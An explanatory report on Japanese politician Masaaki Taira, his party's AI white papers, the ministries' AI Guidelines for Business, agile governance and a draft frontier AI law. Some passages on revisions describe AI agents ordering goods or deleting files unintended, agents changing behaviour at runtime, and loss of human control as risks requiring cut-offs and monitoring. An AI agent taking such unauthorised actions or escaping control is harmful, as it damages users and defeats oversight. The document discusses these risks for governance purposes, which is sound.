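# Masaaki Taira, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and agile governance

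## Who is Masaaki Taira, and how were his party's proposals connected to the Guidelines?

Masaaki Taira is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the years since 1955. He sits in the House of Representatives, the lower chamber of the Diet, Japan's parliament. In 2023 and 2024 a policy team of his party, the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the LDP AI Project Team), published two white papers on artificial intelligence. The second, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) (AI White Paper 2024), is dated 11 April 2024. On 19 April Japan's economy ministry (METI, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry) and its communications ministry (MIC, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications) jointly issued the AI Guidelines for Business (the Guidelines), which are non-binding guidance for companies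 that develop, provide or use AI. The team wanted AI governance in Japan to rely on voluntary compliance with the Guidelines for everyone, and to add a small amount of binding law for the riskiest models.

The two documents came out eight days apart and take a similar direction. According to the drafting history, the ministries and their expert committees wrote the Guidelines, not the party, though the party probably helped to make AI a higher priority for the government in 2023.

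Taira chaired the LDP AI Project Team when it produced its first white paper, and he chaired a sister team on web3, a loose name for internet services built on blockchains. The two teams submitted their papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May 2023, according to an LDP news item that nishio reposted in *AI web3 White Paper*. Taira later served in Shigeru Ishiba's cabinet, from October 2024 to October 2025, as digital minister and as Japan's first minister for cybersecurity. He now heads the LDP's national cybersecurity strategy headquarters, and Kuramae and Ito (蔵前, 伊藤, 2026) interviewed him in that role for the business magazine Toyo Keizai in November 2026, in *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）】*. He also remains involved in AI policy. T4I's *AI & Blockchain*, a 2026 conference programme, lists him as chair of the party's AI and web3 subcommittee, which continues the earlier teams' work and published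 the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) in May.

### Soft law, hard law and the weight of a party paper

Soft law means published rules that companies are expected to follow but that carry no legal penalty, while hard law means binding statutes and regulations that the state can enforce. Companies are not fined for ignoring the Guidelines, but they must still obey existing laws, such as those on personal data and copyright.

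Members of the ministries' expert committees had to explain the difference more than once. At a joint meeting on 14 March 2024 (minutes in MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）…合同会議 議事概要*, 2024), Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University reported hearing from many companies that the draft demanded too much of them. Yoshinaga answered that the draft was soft law, that its checklists were examples, and that each company could start with what it was able to do. Hirano, chair of MIC's AI governance study group, described telling foreign audiences that soft law works in Japan, citing as proof that people wore masks during the pandemic though no law required it. Hirano added that Japan still had to show with evidence that soft law works for AI.

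Papers from a governing party's policy team matter to Japanese ministries because, by long-standing custom, an LDP cabinet sends no bill to the Diet until the party's policy bodies have examined and approved it. Officials who will need that approval have good reason to brief party teams early and read what they publish. A team's paper also gains standing when the party's Policy Research Council adopts it. In a 2023 post that nishio reproduced, Taira announced that the council had approved both the AI and the web3 white papers, which made them LDP policy.

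In a talk reported by Washinmura (2026), Taira said that party proposals reappear as government growth strategy or basic policy two to three weeks later. The timing is at least plausible, since the party's teams publish from late April to May and the government issues its main strategy documents in June. But this is a politician's estimate of his own influence, reported second-hand on a minor website, and it concerns strategies that the cabinet adopts. The Guidelines are different because two ministries could issue them without a vote in the Diet, so the custom of prior approval gave the party no veto over the wording.

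### From the first white paper to Version 1.0

The LDP AI Project Team published its first white paper in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The paper called for a new national AI strategy, a central body to direct it and a stronger domestic base for developing AI. In AI White Paper 2024, the team described the first paper as the "Big Bang" of AI in Japan.

The government acted within weeks. Its new AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight experts led by the computer scientist Yutaka Matsuo, first met on 11 May 2023, two days after the teams went to see Kishida. The council's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list Kishida among those present, along with Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy and later prime minister. On 26 May the council completed an interim list of issues, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), which was mostly about generative AI.

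The official history of the Guidelines begins with that list. METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), the press release for Version 1.0, presents the ministries' work as a response to the council's view that Japan needed to discuss revising its existing guidelines. *Norms in New Technological Domains* (Ichikawa, 2025) states more directly that in June 2023 the council instructed the two ministries to merge their guidelines and update them for generative AI. Tagui Ichikawa observed the process as a member of METI's expert group.

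The ministries' draft appeared in December, before the formal consultation, according to the timeline in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). On 14 December the LDP's digital headquarters, to which the AI team belonged, issued an urgent recommendation on AI safety, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023). The party praised the government's speed and noted that guidelines for domestic businesses were already under consideration. It then argued that other countries were looking beyond rule-making to concrete work on safety, citing the new British and American AI safety institutes among its examples.

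Kishida announced a Japanese institute the same month, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened on 14 February 2024, according to the chronology in a keynote by Hiramoto. The party's recommendation may have helped, but a later Cabinet Office paper attributes the institute to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, the British and American institutes, and an instruction from Kishida at the council's seventh meeting. The summit and the foreign institutes would have been reason enough to create AISI without the party's recommendation.

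The ministries announced the public consultation on 19 January 2024 and took comments from 20 January to 19 February. They received nearly 4,000, according to Yoshinaga. The LDP AI Project Team met with METI and MIC on 26 January and again on 13 March. On 14 March, the ministries' expert bodies met jointly online for an hour and a half. They heard how the ministries had answered the comments, discussed the revised text and left the remaining changes to their two chairs.

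AI White Paper 2024 followed on 11 April. It refers to Version 1.0 as already published, but the ministries did not report Version 1.0 to the AI Strategy Council and publish it until 19 April. The most likely explanation is that the team knew the timetable and wrote for readers who would have both documents. In January, MIC and METI's *Outline of the draft "AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024) had given March as the planned release date, so the team may also have been relying on a schedule that slipped. In either case, the text it described was nearly final by mid-March.

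### How much of the Guidelines came from the party

The case for the party's influence rests mostly on events in 2023. In its December recommendation, the LDP credited the first white paper with several government steps: the creation of the AI Strategy Council, two government teams on AI strategy, and Kishida's proposal of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on principles for advanced AI. The council is the most convincing example, since the team had asked for a central body and the government created one almost immediately. If the white paper did speed up the council's creation, it also sped up the interim list and, through that list, the decision to merge the guidelines.

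This is the party's own account of its influence, though, and the council described its starting point differently. The AI Strategy Council's summary of the interim list, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）*, presents the list as keeping the government's existing strategy and principles while responding to rapid technical change and the G7 summit in Hiroshima. ChatGPT and Japan's G7 presidency would have pressed any government to act in the spring of 2023. The white paper may well have affected how quickly the government acted and through which body, but it is harder to credit it with the substance of the guidelines, which other people wrote over the following year.

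The sessions with the ministries are stronger evidence that the team had access than that it influenced the Guidelines. The 26 January session came early enough for the team's views to reach the drafters alongside the public comments. By 13 March, the revised draft was due to go to the experts the next day, so any change the team wanted would have had to go through the two chairs or the ministries' final edit.

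In February 2024, five volunteers from the LDP team's working group wrote *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura 殿村, Okada 岡田 and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the legal governance of AI. All five also served on METI's committees for the Guidelines. The lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano belonged to METI's eleven-member working group (*ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン ワーキンググループ 委員名簿*), and the law professor Naoto Ikegai is listed in the roster of the expert group above it (*第二回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン 検討会 委員名簿*). Okada also sat on the AI Strategy Council.

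So the party and the ministry were taking advice from some of the same specialists, which probably explains part of the resemblance between their documents. This overlap does not show which influenced the other. The experts could have brought the party's ideas to METI, brought METI's ideas to the party, or given both the same opinion. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, who was not one of the party's advisers, also served on two bodies, the council and METI's expert group. Three of the five attended the joint meeting of 14 March, but the MIC minutes, which cover the main exchanges, record no remarks by them.

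Against party authorship stands the text itself. The Guidelines merge three older ministry documents, and the January outline from MIC and METI matches each main part of the draft with its sources:

| Part of the Guidelines | Main sources |
|---|---|
| Basic philosophy and principles | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (Cabinet Office, 2019); OECD AI Principles (2019) |
| Common principles, and the parts for developers, providers and business users | AI R&D Guidelines (MIC, 2017); AI Utilization Guidelines (MIC, 2019) |
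| Guidance for businesses involved in advanced AI systems | Hiroshima AI Process principles and code of conduct (G7, 2023) |
| Building AI governance inside a company | Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles (METI, 2022) |

The voluntary approach also predates the party's involvement. Ichikawa writes that METI's guidelines confirmed it in January 2022, more than a year before the first LDP white paper on AI. Soft law was already established ministry policy when Taira's team endorsed it.

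Drafting the Guidelines was a large and rather bureaucratic process. The ministries consulted about 100 experts from companies, universities and civic groups, in addition to the committees and the public comments. The consultancies PwC and Boston Consulting Group worked in the secretariat. METI's expert group included consumer organisations and companies such as IBM Japan and the AI developer Preferred Networks. The attendance list for 14 March includes observers from the Digital Agency, the competition authority and the financial regulator, but nobody from a political party.

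None of the official accounts of the drafting mentions a party paper. These accounts include the METI press release and *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a slide deck by the METI official Iino (飯野, 2024), whose history of the Guidelines covers Japanese government documents and texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the EU, the United States and the G7. No passage of Version 1.0 is known to come from the party's proposals.

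This silence has some significance because Japanese officials do sometimes acknowledge party papers. In December 2025 the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee called for a much stronger AISI in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). It wanted the government to use the British institute as its benchmark and to raise the staff from 30 to 60 without delay. The Cabinet Office paper on AISI reproduces the recommendation at length, directly beneath an instruction from Prime Minister Takaichi to aim for 200 people, on the British scale. Nothing comparable has surfaced for the Guidelines, though informal persuasion could still have happened without leaving a trace.

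The documented borrowing went in the other direction. The team took the ministries' text and gave it a political role as the base of the whole system. In early 2024, the team's advisers themselves worked on drafting binding law. In their February paper, Tonomura and colleagues considered whether Japan needed legislation for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. According to Ichikawa, the outline bill that the team presented that month would have required developers of these models to notify and report to the government.

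## What do the Guidelines ask of companies, and how does agile governance work?

The current text is Version 1.2, which the two ministries published on 31 March 2026. The main part, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), explains why companies should take care with AI and what they should aim for. The appendix, MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）* (2026), covers how to do this. It is several times as long and contains sample systems, known risks and suggested practices, with a checklist and a worksheet in separate files. The ministries present these as examples. Companies need not follow the whole appendix, and should write their own checklists to suit their business.

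The "why" of the Guidelines is three values from the Cabinet Office's 2019 principles: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The "what", or what companies should do, depends partly on a company's role.

| Role | Who holds it | Examples of what the ministries ask |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Companies that build or train AI models and systems | Check training data for bias; keep records of development; explain known risks to providers |
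| AI provider | Companies that build AI into a product or service and supply it | Stay within the uses the developer intended; protect personal data; tell people that AI is in use |
| AI business user | Companies that use AI in their work | Follow the provider's instructions; keep personal data out of prompts where it does not belong; have a person make the judgement when AI helps to assess someone |

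One company can hold two or all three roles, and public bodies count as companies for this purpose. The scheme does not cover private individuals or data suppliers.

Ten guiding principles apply to everyone. Seven are for each company to carry out: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three, which companies should pursue with the rest of society, are education, fair competition and innovation. The ministries add twelve points for developers, eleven for providers and seven for business users.

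Some requests are concrete. Under accountability, for example, a company should name a responsible person and keep documents for a set period. Many others come with qualifiers such as "reasonable" or "as necessary", so two companies could read the same request very differently and both believe they comply. For example, a company should tell people how it collected its data and what its system cannot do, but only as far as is necessary and technically possible, and it does not have to reveal algorithms or source code.

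### Advanced systems and the risk-based approach

The Guidelines also contain twelve items from the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 wrote the first eleven for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. These eleven include assessing risks before and after release, publicly reporting a system's abilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, and marking AI-generated content where feasible. The twelfth is to promote responsible use.

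MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) addressed these eleven items to companies involved in advanced AI. The ministries' marked-up comparison of Versions 1.1 and 1.2 shows a new heading that covers all AI actors. The items apply only where "relevant and appropriate", which limits the effect of this change. Few of them will apply to a shop with a scheduling tool, for example. Developers of advanced systems also have a fuller G7 code of conduct to follow. Since February 2025 they have been able to report on how they follow it through a voluntary scheme, as the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune explains.

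The ministries recommend a risk-based approach for all systems, in which a company matches its prevention efforts to the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. Too little effort could hurt people and turn the public against AI, while too much could cost more than the AI is worth. The harms to consider include those to customers and society as well as the company's own losses.

Companies grade the risks themselves. The Guidelines have no legally binding list of banned uses, whereas the EU's AI Act, as the ministries note in the appendix, prohibits certain uses outright. The ministries add that companies shouldn't abandon a project just because a risk appears on their list of risks, and that they need not deal with every listed risk at once. The main penalty the ministries mention for doing too little is that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate.

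### Where agile governance came from

Agile governance is a repeated cycle of setting goals, acting, checking the results and revising both the measures and the goals. It comes from a METI study group on governance for "Society 5.0", the government's name for a future society that closely links digital systems with the physical world. The group published *Governance Innovation* in July 2020. A second report in 2021 set out the agile cycle in detail, and a third followed in 2022.

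The group preferred goals to detailed rules because technology changes faster than legislators can write and amend statutes. A rule that prescribes particular steps can soon be out of date, and may then block better or safer methods. Companies also know more about their own systems than a regulator does. The group therefore proposed that legislators should specify the result society wants and let companies choose how to achieve it, provided they can explain their choices. The group also discussed how the state should monitor and penalise companies, so it was not arguing for soft law alone.

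METI built the cycle into its AI governance guidelines in 2021, and it was carried over into the merged text. The preface to Version 1.2 repeats the group's main reasons, that law lags behind technology and that detailed obligations could hold back innovation, but there the ministries conclude that the goals should be non-binding.

The cycle has six steps for a company:

1. **Analysis of conditions and risks.** The company looks at what the system could do for people and to them, what the public will accept, and how much experience it has with AI. It then decides whether to go ahead.
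2. **Goal setting.** It writes down what it wants its AI governance to achieve, usually as a policy.
3. **Design of the management system.** It chooses the people, procedures and technical controls that should achieve those goals.
4. **Operation.** It runs the system and explains its goals and progress to people outside.
5. **Evaluation.** It checks whether the controls work and improves them.
6. **Renewed analysis.** It looks again at the technology, the law and public opinion, and changes the goals if they no longer fit.

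Steps 1 to 5 resemble ordinary quality control. The sixth makes the method "agile", because a company can meet all its goals and find they are no longer the right ones. The ministries want senior managers to lead the process and treat its cost as an investment.

### One company's cycle

Suppose a regional bank buys access to a language model and puts it into the chat window on its website. The bank and the figures that follow are invented.

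A bank that builds another firm's AI model into a service for the public is a provider, and the firm that trained the model is the developer. If the bank's call-centre staff also use the service, the bank is a business user too. If the bank trains the model further on its own records, then under Version 1.2 of the Guidelines it is also a developer.

The bank starts with a trial of 1,000 questions and finds 30 wrong answers. Most are minor, such as a branch's opening hours, but five misstate the cost of repaying a loan early, a mistake that could cost a customer ¥200,000. The bank also expects some people to type in account numbers, and some not to realise they are talking to software. It decides to launch the service for general questions and leave loan questions to human staff.

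The bank then sets two goals: to make at most one serious error per 1,000 conversations, and to connect any customer who asks to a human within three minutes. To meet them, it limits the model to answering from approved documents, filters out account numbers, keeps logs and puts one executive in charge. Its contract requires the developer to give notice before changing the model. When the service opens, the bank tells customers in the chat window that they are talking to an AI and which questions it cannot answer.

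Staff check a random 4,000 of the first month's 40,000 conversations and find 12 serious errors, or three per 1,000, which is three times the limit. Nine of the 12 come from an old list of fees. The bank assigns one team to keep the list up to date, and the next month staff find three errors in 4,000 conversations, which is within the limit.

Six months later, the developer offers a version that can make transfers. The bank's existing goal covers wrong answers, so it does little to address the risks of a system that can move money. The bank therefore revisits its goals and adds that the customer must confirm every transfer and that staff must approve any above ¥100,000. It could also have declined the new version.

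The bank itself decided what counted as a serious error, how many conversations to check and how many errors to tolerate. With a limit of five per 1,000, the same first month would have counted as a success. The ministries ask companies to explain regularly how they follow the principles, but the bank decides how much detail to give. It does not have to send its goals or results to a ministry, and an outside audit is optional. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate and advise, but no official routinely checks a company's cycle.

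Banks do have other supervisors. In MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回） 議事概要* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 16 February 2026, a lawyer named Ochiai pointed out that the financial industry's computer safety standards already include some content from the Guidelines. A bank may therefore find some of the same requests in standards that its supervisors take seriously. A furniture shop with the same chatbot would still have to obey privacy and consumer law, but it would have no comparable supervisor for its AI.

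### How the ministries revise the Guidelines

The ministries call the Guidelines a living document and say they intend to revise it regularly in the spirit of agile governance. In July 2025 Shiho Nagano, a METI official, put the pace at about one or two updates a year, with no fixed frequency.

"Multi-stakeholder" review means that the government develops the text with outside participants. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) lists these as private companies, practitioners such as lawyers and researchers, and civil society, including consumers. They work mostly in two expert groups, one under each ministry. MIC's group, which Hirano chairs, includes professors, lawyers, and people from Fujitsu, SoftBank, Google and Amazon Web Services, as well as members from Shufuren, a national consumer federation, and from a group that helps older people with technology.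 The ministries and AISI run the secretariat, with PwC as a contractor. Members send in comments and question the secretariat's drafts, and a parent council at MIC approves the result.

Members' comments sometimes change the text. At the February meeting, a member named Nakagawa argued that autonomy in AI is a matter of degree. Hirano suggested a note, an official agreed this was possible, and Version 1.2 has a footnote making the point. Other requests had less effect. On 5 March, according to METI's summary, a member of its expert group found the main text's security advice too general and asked for specific measures, such as running AI agents in isolated environments. The published passage still recommends "reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time".

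The ministries have issued three revisions so far. Version 1.01, of 22 November 2024, was an interim update between the yearly reviews. Version 1.1, of 28 March 2025, was more substantial. According to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, it added material on AI that handles images and sound as well as text, systems that look up documents before answering, and AI that writes code. The ministries also divided the risks into technical ones, such as attacks and false output, and social ones, such as over-reliance on AI, disinformation and energy use. They asked companies to keep illegal content out of training data and to respond properly when rights holders ask about it.

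For Version 1.2, the secretariat reviewed more than 150 comments. The ministries defined AI agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act on their own towards a goal, and "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles. They added risks such as an agent ordering goods or deleting files when nobody intended it to. They also clarified that a company that further trains an existing model counts as a developer, and prepared a short guide for newcomers. According to MIC and METI's summary of the changes, members wanted more specific risks and remedies but worried that a longer text would put off small firms and local governments.

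The method also has a weakness when applied to agents. At the February meeting a member, Hayashi, said that monitoring under the Guidelines mostly consists of periodic checks by people, such as internal audits. An agent that changes its behaviour while running may need technical controls to monitor it in real time and cut it off. The MIC official Fujimoto replied that the three roles were part of the difficulty, since providers could end up with too much responsibility, and that the ministries might need to add a fourth role of "AI operator". Hirano said a review of the roles was unavoidable, but warned that the AI Promotion Act and companies' own arrangements are also based on them.

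The next version is due in late March 2027. The news site 日本時事新聞 described the plans in *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), after MIC's group met on 30 October. The secretariat conceded that Version 1.2's advice on agents was basic and poorly organised, and proposed setting out what developers, providers and business users should each do. To stop a misbehaving agent, for instance, the developer would build in an automatic cut-off, the provider would monitor the whole service, and the business user would have a shutdown procedure ready. For robots, the proposals include emergency stop buttons and safety devices that work independently of the software. A new working group is reviewing the list of risks.

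On this timetable, organised advice on controlling agents will come two years after the first passages on agents appeared in Version 1.1. That is probably faster than amending a statute each time, but slow for a technology that companies already use.

### How open is the process?

The public cannot see all of this work. 日本時事新聞 reported that the proposals for revising the risks, along with a redraft of the preface, went only to members of the group and did not appear on the meeting's web page. The site did not criticise this, but it is open to criticism because companies are likely to use the official list when they analyse their own risks, so an omission could carry over into many companies' plans. The people best placed to notice an omission may be those whom AI has harmed, and few of them sit on expert committees.

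MIC also restricted the drafts of Version 1.2 to members in February 2026. The process later became more open. IPA's *AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 第9回 議事次第* (2026), an agenda from the public agency that houses AISI, shows that METI's group met in public on 5 March, with the drafts among its papers and no such restriction marked. MIC had also published a list of the main issues in December, and its minutes record who said what.

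By 5 March, however, publication was less than four weeks away. MIC's timetable for Version 1.2 gave members two weeks in October to comment but included no public comment period. Version 1.0 had gone through a month of public consultation.

The promise of multi-stakeholder review is therefore kept in one important respect, because consumer representatives see the restricted papers and can object to them. Their comments cannot replace an open consultation, where people not selected by a ministry can point out what the committee missed. It can be reasonable to keep early drafts private, since companies might mistake a provisional list for settled advice, and the secretariat described its October papers as material for discussion only. Keeping drafts private is much harder to justify once the wording is nearly final, but the timetable reported for the 2027 revision again provides for members'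 comments and mentions no public consultation.

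## Why did Taira's team make voluntary guidelines the base layer, and what did it want on top?

In Chapter 3 of AI White Paper 2024, the LDP AI Project Team argued for making the Guidelines the base layer of AI governance, meaning the rules for everyone, with stricter rules on top for special cases. The argument has five steps:

1. AI changes quickly, and its risks vary a great deal.
2. Rigid rules fall behind a technology like this.
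3. Companies should therefore assess and reduce the risks of their own systems, using the Guidelines.
4. Safety and competitiveness support each other.
5. By governing AI in this way, Japan can become the "world's most AI-friendly country".

The first three steps are close to METI's earlier argument for agile governance. The LDP added the national goal, which its AI White Paper 2.0 traces to the team's first white paper in 2023.

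The variety of risks matters here as much as the speed of change. A single rule for software that reads X-rays and software that sorts a shop's email would be too weak for the first or too strict for the second. If each company starts from its own risks, legislators don't have to write one rule for both.

The fourth step needs more support than the others. In a Cabinet Office paper of May 2024, the government's AI Strategy Team similarly argued that innovation and guardrails are not opposites, because innovation needs suitable guardrails. This is convincing when customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and will pay more for the safe one, but less so when the harm falls on other people. For example, someone cheated with a cloned voice was probably never a customer of the company that made the cloning software.

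### The binding layer

On top of the voluntary guidelines, the team wanted "minimum necessary" hard law for AI models with extremely high risks, and a review of the sector laws that govern medicine, finance and automated driving. Summaries of its position often leave this out. Those sectors already have licences and supervisors, so the state can adjust existing duties there without writing a general AI law. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* defends the country's mix of soft and hard law and says people sometimes mistake it for "hands-off" regulation.

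The team's advisers had outlined much the same structure two months before the white paper. In the slides for their draft law, Tonomura and colleagues showed existing law governing the conduct of developers, providers and users, with sector laws alongside it. The Hiroshima AI Process guidelines covered mainly developers and providers, and each country would decide how to make companies follow them. Tonomura's group left open whether frontier models needed their own law.

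The draft Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI, dated 16 February 2024, set out what the team wanted on top of the voluntary guidelines. It was an outline that left many points open. Atsumi & Sakai's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law"* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, calls it a private proposal by members of the team. The LDP's intentions seemed more definite in the press. Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* relayed a newspaper story that the party would ask the government for a law that year, and that the team would draft rules with penalties for companies such as OpenAI.

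Tonomura and colleagues argued that the EU, the United States and China were all moving from guidelines towards binding rules for frontier models, and they described two scenarios in which Japan alone had no such rules. In the first, a large American company normally gives the Japanese government some information voluntarily. After an accident, the company deals first with the American and European authorities, which can compel it to answer. Japan gets less information, and gets it later, and the damage spreads. In the second, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a service in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's design, training data or security. Tonomura and colleagues worried more about the government's lack of information than about its inability to punish a developer.

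### What the draft law would have required

The draft covered developers of foundation models, which are large general models that other companies build products on. The government would designate those above a certain scale and with certain purposes. According to Atsumi & Sakai, the drafters did not intend to include small models or start-ups. Tonomura and colleagues had not decided whether to measure scale by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), training data or something else. They also left open whether developers would have to notify the government first, and whether the law would apply only to models used in services offered in Japan.

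A designated developer would have had seven duties:

- to test models in especially risky areas, using both its own staff and outsiders;
- to share information about risks with other companies and governments;
- to invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model;
- to have third parties look for weaknesses and report them;
- to adopt ways of telling users when they are dealing with generative AI;
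- to publish what its AI can and cannot do;
- to promote research on the risks of AI to society.

In 2023, 15 companies made eight promises to the American government. The draft turned seven of them into duties. It left out the eighth, a promise to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which would have been hard to enforce.

Under co-regulation, the law would state companies' duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards and codes for meeting them. Tonomura and colleagues pointed to the technical standards behind the EU's AI Act and to Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms.

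Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as AISI. The government would review the reports, publish its findings and, in some cases, tell a developer to correct a problem. After a breach or an incident, it could demand more information and inspect the developer's premises. The draft did not ban any type of model or service.

Taira's team proposed fines and criminal penalties but set no amounts, and it was not quite consistent about what would trigger them. Its detailed slide mentions failures to report and disobeyed orders, while its one-page summary mentions breaches of duties in general, which could include doing too little testing. Under the slide's narrower version, a developer with poor safety arrangements could avoid a penalty by reporting them honestly and then obeying any order to improve. The government chose the narrower version in the outline it presented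 in November 2026, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

### What Taira himself has said

Taira's public remarks are more general than his team's papers, and he has said little about the Guidelines by name. He has talked mostly about making Japan friendly to AI and, more recently, about threats.

Taira's clearest statement on regulation dates from around the middle of 2023, when the AI Strategy Council was new. CoinGeek, a trade news site, quoted him as saying that Japan was not thinking of strict regulation and that "there will be as few regulations as possible". He added that foreign technology companies often asked him about this. His team had sounded less settled in April. In the summary of its first white paper, it mentioned AI models' plausible lies and the spread of sophisticated fakes, and concluded that it was time to reconsider how far Japan should stand from Western regulation. The two positions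 are compatible, since "as few as possible" need not mean none.

As digital minister he held the same position. On 4 February 2025 he spoke to the government's expert panels as they approved an interim report on AI law. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), he described Japan's policy as minimising risk and maximising benefit to become the world's most AI-friendly country, and called this basic stance unshakable. He also said the government would actively use AI itself while checking that it was safe. An interview that October, Gakusei Shinbun's *Masaaki Taira, Member of the House of Representatives* (2025), repeats the "AI-friendly" goal in its headline.

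By 2026 Taira was talking much more about danger. In a keynote on 12 June, according to the host's summary in Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), he again said that Japan had deliberately avoided the EU's stricter approach. He credited this with attracting, by his own figure, six to seven trillion yen of data centre investment. But he also named four risks that no country can manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve autonomously, and the loss of human control. He wanted international rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons, and insisted that China take part.

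His interview with Kuramae and Ito, published on 7 November 2026, was about cyberattacks. They asked why he wanted a response headquarters in the prime minister's office when Japan already had a new cyber defence law and a national cybersecurity office. Taira compared the situation to the early days of Covid-19 and to a major earthquake or typhoon, when the government sets up such a headquarters. He said people in his constituency were asking whether their money in the bank was safe.

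Taira's emphasis has changed, mainly in how he describes the risks, but his goal of an AI-friendly country has lasted from 2023 to 2026. He now stresses international rules and a stronger state response to attacks, and in these remarks he did not call for new duties on AI developers in Japan. According to the headline of the November interview, the government can also work closely with American frontier AI companies if something happens. That would ease the worry about American companies in the 2024 draft, but it relies on cooperation. The draft expressed doubt that cooperation would hold up in an emergency when other governments had legal powers and Japan did not.

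The party's papers have moved further toward binding rules than Taira's speeches. In AI White Paper 2.0, the subcommittee he chairs asked the government to consider penalties for operators that act in bad faith and ignore its requests under the AI Promotion Act. It also asked the government to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important to society should have to report on their safety arrangements. The subcommittee described the 2024 draft as the foundation of the Act, which is generous because the Act has no penalties for companies.

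### Does speed count against binding duties?

METI's study group had argued that technical detail should stay out of statutes because the technology changes quickly. That is a good reason to prefer general rules over detailed ones, but a much weaker reason to prefer voluntary rules over binding ones. A statute can require adequate testing and leave the methods and thresholds to cabinet orders or industry standards, which are quicker to change.

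Atsumi & Sakai, the team's own advisers, explain that the private sector would decide matters such as the scale and frequency of tests, to keep up with the technology. The duty to test would still have been binding.

Seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council reached a similar view in June 2026. In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*, Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues (2026) recommended revising rules constantly and quickly to keep up with AI, and writing rules about results instead of detailed specifications. They said this could mean new or stricter rules where the risk called for them. The lawyer Takafumi Ochiai also co-wrote the Atsumi & Sakai newsletter, so the two opinions are not entirely independent.

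In 2024 the team cited the speed of AI's development as a reason to put voluntary rules first. AI White Paper 2.0 goes further and uses it as an argument for legislation. Japan has usually begun to legislate after a serious accident or harm. The subcommittee argued that AI now moves too fast for this, and that the Diet should keep reviewing and updating hard law before harm occurs.

The best reply from defenders of the voluntary base is that the burden of proof lies with those who want binding duties. According to JD Supra's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025*, the interim report that the panels approved in February 2025 recommended that Japan rely on existing law, sector rules and soft law as far as possible, and add new regulation only where companies' voluntary efforts are not enough. On this view, defenders do not have to prove that binding duties are impossible to write, only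 that they have costs and that most uses of AI do not need them. Companies did worry about the costs. In the public consultation on the report, 38 organisations sent 340 comments, and many asked the government not to go too far with investigations and outside certification.

This is a reasonable defence of voluntary rules for the shop with the email software. It works less well for frontier models, where waiting for voluntary efforts to fail could mean waiting for a disaster. The team did not rely on it there. Rapid progress in AI does still make it hard to decide whom a frontier law should cover. A parameter count that identifies the most powerful models one year may include ordinary ones two years later, or miss smaller models that have become just as capable. Leaving the threshold to a later rule makes it easier to correct, but officials would still have to notice in time that it needed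 correcting.

### What would make an unwilling company comply?

Although the Guidelines carry no fines, their defenders expect Japanese companies to do what the government asks. The International Bar Association's *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* similarly predicts that the AI Promotion Act will work through political signals and administrative coordination, in line with a Japanese tradition of "regulation by guidance". Hirano made a similar argument with the example of masks during the pandemic.

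A large Japanese company deals with the same ministries for decades over permits, subsidies and contracts, so it has good reason not to annoy them. A foreign developer that sells access to its model over the internet has much less to lose. Informal pressure sometimes works on foreign developers too. AI White Paper 2.0 records that, after a foreign company's video generator produced material resembling famous Japanese works, requests from the government or the LDP in some cases brought a degree of improvement from foreign operators. But that is a modest claim, and in these cases the harm was public and the rights holders were complaining loudly. A developer that quietly skips its safety tests would face no such pressure, because nobody outside the company would know.

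Voluntary rules can also be unfair to careful companies, which pay for testing that their rivals skip. Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues recommended stronger enforcement partly to keep competition fair.

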